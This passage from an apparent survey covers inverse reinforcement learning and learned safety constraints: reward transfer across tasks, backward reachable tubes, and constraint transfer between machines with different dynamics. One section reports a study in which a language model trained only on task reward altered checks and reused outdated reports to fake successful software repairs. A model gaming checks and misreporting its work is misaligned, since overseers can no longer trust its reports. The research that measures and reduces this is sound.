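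In the first experiment, an expert learned to reach a point behind a wall at the right speed and supplied 60,000 recorded runs. The policy trained during IRL also learned to move at this speed. But a new agent trained on the final f, with the same task and target position, reached the target every time at the wrong speed. The result was similar for the reward on action size and for two other tasks.

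The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. The new agent's failure is stronger evidence that f was useless, since shaping can lower the correlation without affecting behaviour.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) had reported similar failures with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. In one experiment, a simulated runner practised for between one and eight million steps while the algorithm learned its reward. Longer practice made this runner better but made new runners trained on the final reward worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled runner produces too few recordings of bad running, so the reward gives poor guidance to a beginner. The same could happen in IRL, where the policy increasingly resembles the expert.

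They also tested an environment with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and the reward network mistakenly gave some places there very high values. Some new agents went to these places and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. If a learned common-sense reward had such an error at a hazard, the agent would be attracted to the hazard.

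The amount of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and the policies did almost as well as possible in all three. But performance in glucose monitoring got worse when policies trained for many more steps than the algorithm had used to repair the reward.

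A correlation of 0.18 is unusually low for learning from a single task. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the rewards that AIRL recovered had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true ones over six tasks, although it was only 0.44 in the simulated kitchen. The 0.18 and 0.66 figures measure different things, because AIRL had to recover the whole reward, while Glazer and colleagues' network had to recover what remained after subtracting a known task reward.

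### Several targets, then several tasks

For each of five tasks, Glazer and colleagues next learned a separate f from five versions of the task, each with a different target, such as a drawer in a different place. Each expert supplied 10,000 runs, so each f came from 50,000 runs, fewer than in the first experiment. Any improvement therefore had to come from variety, not more data.

New agents now came close to the desired behaviour on targets not in the demonstrations, reaching 82% to 93% of the desired speed and 90% to 92% of the desired action size, depending on the task. On other tasks, they averaged only 33% of the speed (range 20% to 50%) and 56% of the action size (range 43% to 63%). In a later test on an unseen task, an agent with no common-sense reward reached 40% of the speed and 52% of the action size, so the learned reward probably helped little or not at all outside its own task.

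The failure on action size is especially informative because the true reward depends only on the action. The network for f also receives the state as input, but a single task covers only some of the possible states, so the network can't learn from the data that the reward is the same in the others.

In the last experiment, the demonstrations covered six tasks with five targets each, and the new agent had to learn a task that was not among them.

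| Agent on the unseen task | Speed | Success | Action size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, with the true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward plus learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap to the expert on speed and 86% on action size, with almost no loss of success. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Multi-task AIRL, which had to infer each task's whole reward, did badly even though it also received demonstrations of the test task. This suggests that knowing the task part helps a lot.

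Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason why more tasks can help. They assume that every agent's reward is a mixture of the same few components, so the method can learn about a state from any agent that visits it. In their experiments, it recovered a task's reward in states that the task's own agent had not visited. Glazer and colleagues' split is a simpler case, with one unknown component that has the same weight in every task.

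It is less clear that their results would carry over to hazards. An expert who moves at the right speed demonstrates it at every step, but one who never breaks a plate gives only indirect evidence that plates should not be broken, and only in places where breaking one would have helped with the task. Glazer and colleagues also reported how trained agents behaved, but not how often they departed from that behaviour while learning.

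### Finding the way back to demonstrated behaviour

Few people could record 10,000 demonstrations of a household chore. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses 2 to 25 demonstrations of the new task and 200 of each related task. The agent can practise only the new task. The reward has one part for recognising expert behaviour and another for guiding the agent when it strays.

The first part is a discriminator d that receives one complete demonstration and a single step, and estimates whether the step is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. In training, steps from the same task are positive examples, and steps from other tasks or from the agent's own practice are negative ones. The network can therefore learn to judge in general whether a step fits a demonstration, which also helps on tasks with few demonstrations.

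This is almost the opposite of looking for what all tasks share. Carrying a plate carefully might be part of both setting and clearing a table, so when an expert does it in one task, that step would be a positive example when paired with that task and a negative one when paired with the other. Only behaviour that no expert shows, such as dropping the plate, is always negative.

The second part estimates the distance p(s) from a state to the nearest state in the demonstrations of the new task. Measuring this directly would require trying every route, so the algorithm instead makes p as large as possible while keeping it at zero in demonstrated states and letting it fall by at most 0.001 with each step the agent takes. This gives the length of the shortest route back using only steps seen so far. The algorithm also treats the agent's own states as demonstrated if d rates them as likely enough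 to show expert behaviour.

The full reward is

d(s, a) + 100 × [p(s) − p(s′)]

Suppose the agent strays 30 steps from the demonstrations. Each step away reduces its reward by 0.1, for a total of 3, and the agent regains that 3 by returning. The second part is therefore another case of potential-based shaping, apart from discounting and changes in p during training. It guides the agent back without making any place permanently unattractive. An agent that has only a shared penalty lacks this guidance, as the lava mazes showed.

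Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks. Starting positions varied randomly, as did the positions of objects in most tasks. The agent succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods on each task. It had the highest success rate on every task except the maze, where it succeeded in 94.1% of attempts, compared with 96.0% for a method that rewards progress along the demonstrated routes.

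Both parts of the reward contributed. Without demonstrations of other tasks, the agent did about as well in most environments as with the guidance alone. Increasing the number of other tasks from two to four improved block stacking, but increasing it to eight made little further difference. The method lost its clear advantage when there were 200 demonstrations of the new task.

Liu and Zhang measured success but not harm. Their reward also can't pass the test that Glazer and colleagues set, because it changes with the policy during training. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it can't train a new policy from scratch, so each new agent would have to learn its own reward.

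### Penalising violations directly

An agent can also learn to respect rules across tasks without demonstrations, if something reports each violation. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model to do simulated office work by calling software tools. The instructions for each task stated its rules. Every task could be completed without breaking the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earned more reward than any run that followed them.

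Shen compared two versions of the model. One learned from the task reward alone. For the other, the reward was

r_task − λI

where I is 1 if the run broke a rule at any point, even if the model corrected this later, and λ is 1. In one workflow, the best permitted run earned 0.87 and a run with violations could earn 0.91, so a penalty of 1 was more than enough to make compliance the best choice.

In one experiment, the model trained only on repairing software and publishing evidence that it worked. Under the rules, it could not change the checks or reuse outdated reports. Trained on the task reward alone, it broke the rules in all 48 test runs and did little real repair work, because false reports earned a high score more easily. With the penalty added, it broke no rules in 48 runs and did far more of the repairs.

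Shen then tested both versions, without further training, on a task where the model divides a budget across several periods and must not exceed an authorised total. A violation counts as profitable if it earns more than any permitted run could.

| In 62 test runs | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a profitable violation | 20 (32.3%) | 28 (45.2%) | 17 (27.4%) |
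| Runs with any violation | 39 (62.9%) | 46 (74.2%) | 39 (62.9%) |

The fall from 45.2% to 27.4% is the difference between the two trained versions. The version trained with the penalty had only three fewer profitable violations than the original model, and the same number of runs with any violation. Most of the penalty's benefit on the new task therefore came from avoiding the damage done by training on the task reward alone. When Shen raised the authorised total, the version trained with the penalty produced more value than the one trained only on the task reward, so it wasn't safer just because it did less. Shen used one trained model of each kind, so it is unclear how much these results would vary if the training were repeated.

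Glazer and colleagues pass a learned reward to a new agent, but Shen also transfers the model itself rather than a shared penalty, moving it to a new task where it reads a new set of rules. Shen's model may have learned to take written instructions more seriously, which would not help a kitchen robot follow a rule that nobody has written down. The model also had to break rules during training to receive the penalty.

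Transfer was stronger in another experiment, where the model trained on two tasks with limited resources. Shen then tested it on a task in which it had to release finished work and the requirements for evidence and approval changed partway through. The original model completed the work without a violation in 67.2% of runs. Training on the task reward alone lowered that rate to 53.1%, while training with the penalty raised it to 89.1%.

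## 2025–2026: what a learned constraint marks, and what happens when the dynamics change

Suppose a car that can't steer is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop, so if it is still going 10 m/s at 8 metres from the wall, it will crash whatever the driver does. The failure set contains only the states in which the harm has already happened, here the car touching the wall. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the driver can no longer prevent the harm, here those in which the car is closer to the wall than v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration.

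| Speed | Tube with braking of 5 m/s² | Tube with braking of 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

Qadri and colleagues showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable (the backward reachable tube), rather than the failure states alone. This is useful to an exploring agent because a penalty for touching a wall comes too late for a car driving toward it at 10 m/s. But the tube depends on the car's brakes, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another.

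### Why safe demonstrations can't reveal the failure set

Suppose one driver's rule is never to touch the wall and another's is never to enter the tube. Any policy that enters the tube will later touch the wall, and the tube includes the failure set (here, touching the wall), so the two rules permit exactly the same policies, and the same ones earn the most reward. This is the paper's lemma, and it means that safe demonstrations can't show which rule the driver had in mind.

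The lemma requires episodes long enough for the crash to happen. If every episode ended half a second after the car came within 8 metres of the wall, a driver who cared only about avoiding contact could enter the tube freely.

The lemma leaves both answers open, and the paper's theorem shows which one the algorithm returns. The proof compares visitation densities, which describe how often a policy visits each state:

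1. In the first round there is no constraint, and the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). Such an agent gives every path some probability, so its density ρ₀(s) is positive in every state.
2. The demonstrator maximises the same sum within the true constraint. By the lemma, the demonstrator's density ρ_E(s) is zero in the tube. Outside the tube it is positive, because the bonus for randomness favours trying everything that the rule permits.
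3. The algorithm looks for a cost function that is high in the agent's states and low in the demonstrator's. The best one, up to a constant, is log(ρ₀(s)/ρ_E(s)).
4. This cost is infinite where ρ_E(s) is zero and finite everywhere else, so the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

Say the unconstrained agent spends 2% of its time 30 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and another 2% at the same speed 8 metres away. The demonstrator spends 1% of the time in the first state and none in the second. The costs are log 2 (0.69) for the first state and infinity for the second, although the car isn't touching the wall in either.

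The theorem assumes an exact solver and a demonstrator who visits the whole safe region. Real demonstrators miss some safe states, and those states also get an infinite cost. Using many tasks relaxes the second assumption. The proof can use the sum of all the demonstrators' densities, so one visit in one task is enough to make a state's cost finite. Further tasks can therefore remove false positives outside the tube, but they can't shrink the tube itself, since no safe demonstrator ever enters it.

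The proof also holds only if every safe state can be reached without breaking the rule, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, the simulated ant in Kim and colleagues' maze could walk through walls. If walls completely surrounded one cell, an unconstrained ant would sometimes visit it, but a safe demonstrator that started elsewhere never would. The cell would get an infinite cost even though standing in it is harmless. A task that started in that cell would supply the missing demonstrations.

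### A simulated car and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues. A simulated car had to travel between about 200 pairs of starting points and goals without touching a round obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. It had a base forward speed of 0.6, which the controls could raise or lower by up to 1.5 in an agile version and 0.7 in a sluggish one. The same limits applied to its turning speed. A disturbance could also push the car at up to 0.6 along each of the two axes.

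These numbers explain why the two cars have different tubes. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the disturbance can push it (at most 0.85, with both axes combined), so it can always back away from an obstacle straight ahead. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so it will hit the obstacle if the disturbance pushes it that way and it has no room to turn.

For each version, Qadri and colleagues trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was, and ran the algorithm for five rounds. They treated states with a learned cost above 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, as probably unsafe. For comparison, they computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of eight million states. The learned regions resembled the computed tubes, and the sluggish car's region was larger. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues point out that experiments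 with inverse constraint learning commonly use agile systems, so the method appears to find the failure set.

The experiment supports the theorem, but it covers only one simple system and three random seeds. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision and recall, although according to the caption these scores are measured against the failure set, not the tube. They attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrators seldom visited. More tasks would have helped, but each one requires training a separate policy. Poor coverage could also be mistaken for the main result, because a ring of safe but unvisited states around the obstacle looks much like a tube.

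### Moving a constraint to another machine

The transfer results in the same paper are theoretical. Qadri and colleagues consider three machines with the same states but different control. The first is agile enough that its tube is just the failure set. The second is moderately agile and has a larger tube, and the third is sluggish and has the largest. Each tube contains the smaller ones.

If the constraint comes from the most agile machine, it amounts to "don't touch the wall". By the lemma, the sluggish machine's best policy is the same under this rule as under its own tube, so the transfer does no harm once the sluggish machine has learned the task.

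A constraint learned from a vehicle with weaker brakes is too strict for one with stronger brakes. Suppose a truck brakes at 2.5 m/s² and a car at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, a constraint learned from the truck keeps the car at least 20 metres from the wall, although the car can stop in 10 metres. At 10 metres from the wall, it limits the car to 7.1 m/s. If a new task starts the car at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

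Qadri and colleagues expected some excess caution even when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one. That caution doesn't follow if the tubes are nested, as they assume. A sluggish truck that drives safely never enters its own tube, so it never enters the smaller tube of a more agile car, which lies inside it. The car's exact tube therefore forbids nothing that the truck could safely do.

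However, the lemma covers only the best policy, not the harm done while learning it. A truck that starts with the rule "don't touch the wall" gets no warning when it is 15 metres away and moving at 10 m/s, already too late to stop, so it has to discover most of its tube by crashing. During exploration, a constraint that is too large therefore wastes reward, while one that is too small allows accidents in the new task.

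Reusing a whole policy is even riskier. If a truck starts braking where the car would, 10 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at 7.1 m/s. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that differences between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its algorithm trains the agent against an opponent whose interference simulates errors in the dynamics. It then adjusts the constraint until the robust policy matches the demonstrations.

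### Experiments with changed bodies and slippery grids

The earlier paper *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had already transferred a constraint between robots. It took a constraint learned on a simulated ant, which had to stay out of the region x < −3, and applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point-shaped robot with a different task, circling the origin at a distance of 10. Both new robots performed as well as an expert. Constraints from a plain classifier and from a modified imitation method also prevented all violations, but they forbade so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

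For the point robot, the learned constraint could depend only on position, because the robot had no equivalent of the ant's other measurements. Using only position makes a rule easier to transfer but less informative. With the brakes above, a machine five metres from a wall is safe at 1 m/s but will crash at 10 m/s, and a rule based only on position can't distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, provided the new machine can match the demonstrator's behaviour on those features.

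Yue and colleagues changed both the dynamics and the rewards in four small grids. They raised the chance that a random action would replace the agent's choice from 5% to 10%, and raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. Agents with the learned constraint ended up safe and earned as much as the expert, while agents with a fixed penalty became unsafe. The higher goal rewards could have outweighed the penalties on their own, so it is unclear how much the change in dynamics mattered. The guarantee also covers only absolute bans. With a limit above zero, new dynamics can offset a learned cost too, though a change in reward still affects it less than it affects a penalty.

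They also derived a bound on how far the truly best policy can fall short of the optimum under a transferred constraint:

(2/η) × max{½d² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ}

Here d is the error in the learned cost, ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour under the new dynamics. The angle θ measures how much the old and new dynamics differ, ε₁ is the shortfall with the new reward but the old dynamics, and η and σ are constants. If the learned cost is exactly right, d is zero and the change in dynamics adds nothing. Otherwise the first term grows with the angle, and is about eight times larger at 30° than at 10°. The bound assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every policy visits every safe state with some minimum frequency. If the true constraint is the failure set and the algorithm returns the tube, d is likely to be above zero even with perfect demonstrations.

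### Removing the dynamics from the constraint

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and taking the minimum of those constraints. A state then counts as unsafe only if it lies in every tube.

With the truck, the car and a race car that brakes at 10 m/s², the tubes at 10 m/s are 20, 10 and 5 metres long. Their intersection is just the race car's 5-metre tube, so the other two add nothing. The remedy should help more when the machines have different strengths. If one brakes hard but turns slowly and another turns quickly but brakes poorly, each can escape from places where the other can't, and the intersection is smaller than either tube.

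As with constraints from different tasks, the minimum misses a hazard if even one of the constraints misses it. Qadri and colleagues left the idea for future work, and it seems no one has published a test of it yet. Karimpanal and colleagues didn't test it with their altered grids, because they moved the obstacles but kept the agent's abilities the same.

### Unsafe, or merely not visited

Even with fixed dynamics, a learned constraint can rule out safe places because no demonstrator visited them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses this without inferring a constraint. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, uses Q-learning to estimate how safe states are, including those outside the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method does infer a constraint, from safe demonstrations alone, and uses two sources of evidence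 for where it lies.

The first source is simulated behaviour. The algorithm fits a dynamics model to the demonstrations and takes 24-step stretches from them. For each stretch, it creates 64 variants by adding random noise to the actions, then runs the variants and the original actions through the model from the same starting state. It scores each run by its reward plus the estimated value of its final state. If a variant scores higher than the original, the algorithm raises the average cost of the states it visits.

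Zhang and colleagues proved that such a variant must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the value estimates are exact. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have followed the variant, continued safely from its end and earned more reward. Chou and colleagues applied the same reasoning in 2018 to paths that scored better than the demonstrated one. In both methods, an unused route is evidence of a constraint only if it would have scored better than the route the demonstrator took.

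The other source is the demonstrations, through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a constrained optimum. If a small change would have earned more reward and the demonstrator didn't make it, a constraint must have prevented it at that point, which helps locate the boundary. The algorithm also requires the cost to be zero or less at demonstrated states and discourages values far below zero, so that these states don't all appear equally far from danger.

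The constraint needs to be trained on both the simulated variants and the optimality conditions. When it was trained only on the simulated variants, it rejected every recorded step in a separate dataset for all five robots tested. Robots trained with that constraint earned little or no reward, and three of them had few violations mostly because they made no progress. The constraint trained only on the optimality conditions was too permissive for four of the five robots.

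### What the October 2026 experiments found

The next table compares the full method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings but needs some that may contain violations. Violations are the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, over ten random seeds. The ranking score is the probability that a random unsafe state gets a higher cost than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

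| Robot and forbidden behaviour | Steps allowed by the true rule | Steps allowed by the learned rule | Ranking score | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 0.83 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, rotating four joints too fast | 63% | 53% | 0.62 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, bending its foot too far | 45% | 24% | 0.60 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, going too far back | 51% | 36% | 0.99 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
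| Walker, moving too fast | 26% | 20% | 0.71 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The new method had fewer violations on every robot, although it learned its constraint from 50,000 safe steps and ICSDICE used 200,000 more. But it still doesn't reliably distinguish unsafe states from unvisited ones. The learned constraint was too strict for all five robots, and for the hopper it allowed only about half of what it should have. Two of the ranking scores are not far above chance. A good ranking didn't guarantee safe behaviour, since the half-cheetah had the best score but the smallest reduction in violations.

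The robots' final policies did depend on the extra recordings. To compare all the methods in the same way, Zhang and colleagues trained these policies on data that included the 200,000 possibly unsafe steps, after removing the steps that each learned constraint rejected. Their method learns the constraint without unsafe data, but this experiment doesn't show how well a robot would do if its policy were also trained without such data.

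When checked against the true rules, at least 92% of the selected simulated variants contained a real violation, and between 75% and 100% of their states were unsafe, depending on the robot. For the half-cheetah, none of the variants broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step, because new actions take time to change the robot's position. Training raises the average cost over the whole variant, including these early steps. Some of the early states may already be in the tube and others may be false positives, but the published figures don't separate the two.

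In four two-dimensional mazes, where the learned shapes were easier to see, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time spent in unsafe places fell in every maze, from 20% to 8.5% in one and from 14% to 8% in another. A planner with the true map also cut some corners and spent up to 6% of its time in unsafe places.

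The overlap figures have two limitations. The evaluation marked the 15% of positions with the highest cost as unsafe for every method, so it tested whether a method ranked positions correctly, but not whether it would forbid the right number of them. The evaluation also set the speed to zero everywhere. A stationary agent next to an obstacle can stay there, so at zero speed the tube is hardly larger than the obstacle. The maps therefore can't show whether the method learned to require more distance at higher speeds.

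Much less data is enough when the form of the rule is known in advance. With one demonstration per robot, a separate version of the method estimated the radius of a round obstacle as 0.22 for a simulated swimmer, where the true value was 0.20, and recovered it exactly for a quadcopter. It estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98, where the true limit was −3. For an ant with the same limit, it returned −2.05, which would exclude almost a full unit of safe positions. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain regularity conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the recovered limit by at most a roughly proportional amount. The proof doesn't cover a switch to a robot with very different dynamics.

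The simulated variants provide evidence of a hazard only where crossing it would increase reward. Two of the five robots had a speed limit and were rewarded for speed, so nearly any improvement pushed them towards the forbidden region. Demonstrations of other tasks could reveal more hazards, but Zhang and colleagues used a single task in each environment and did not test the learned constraints on a new task.
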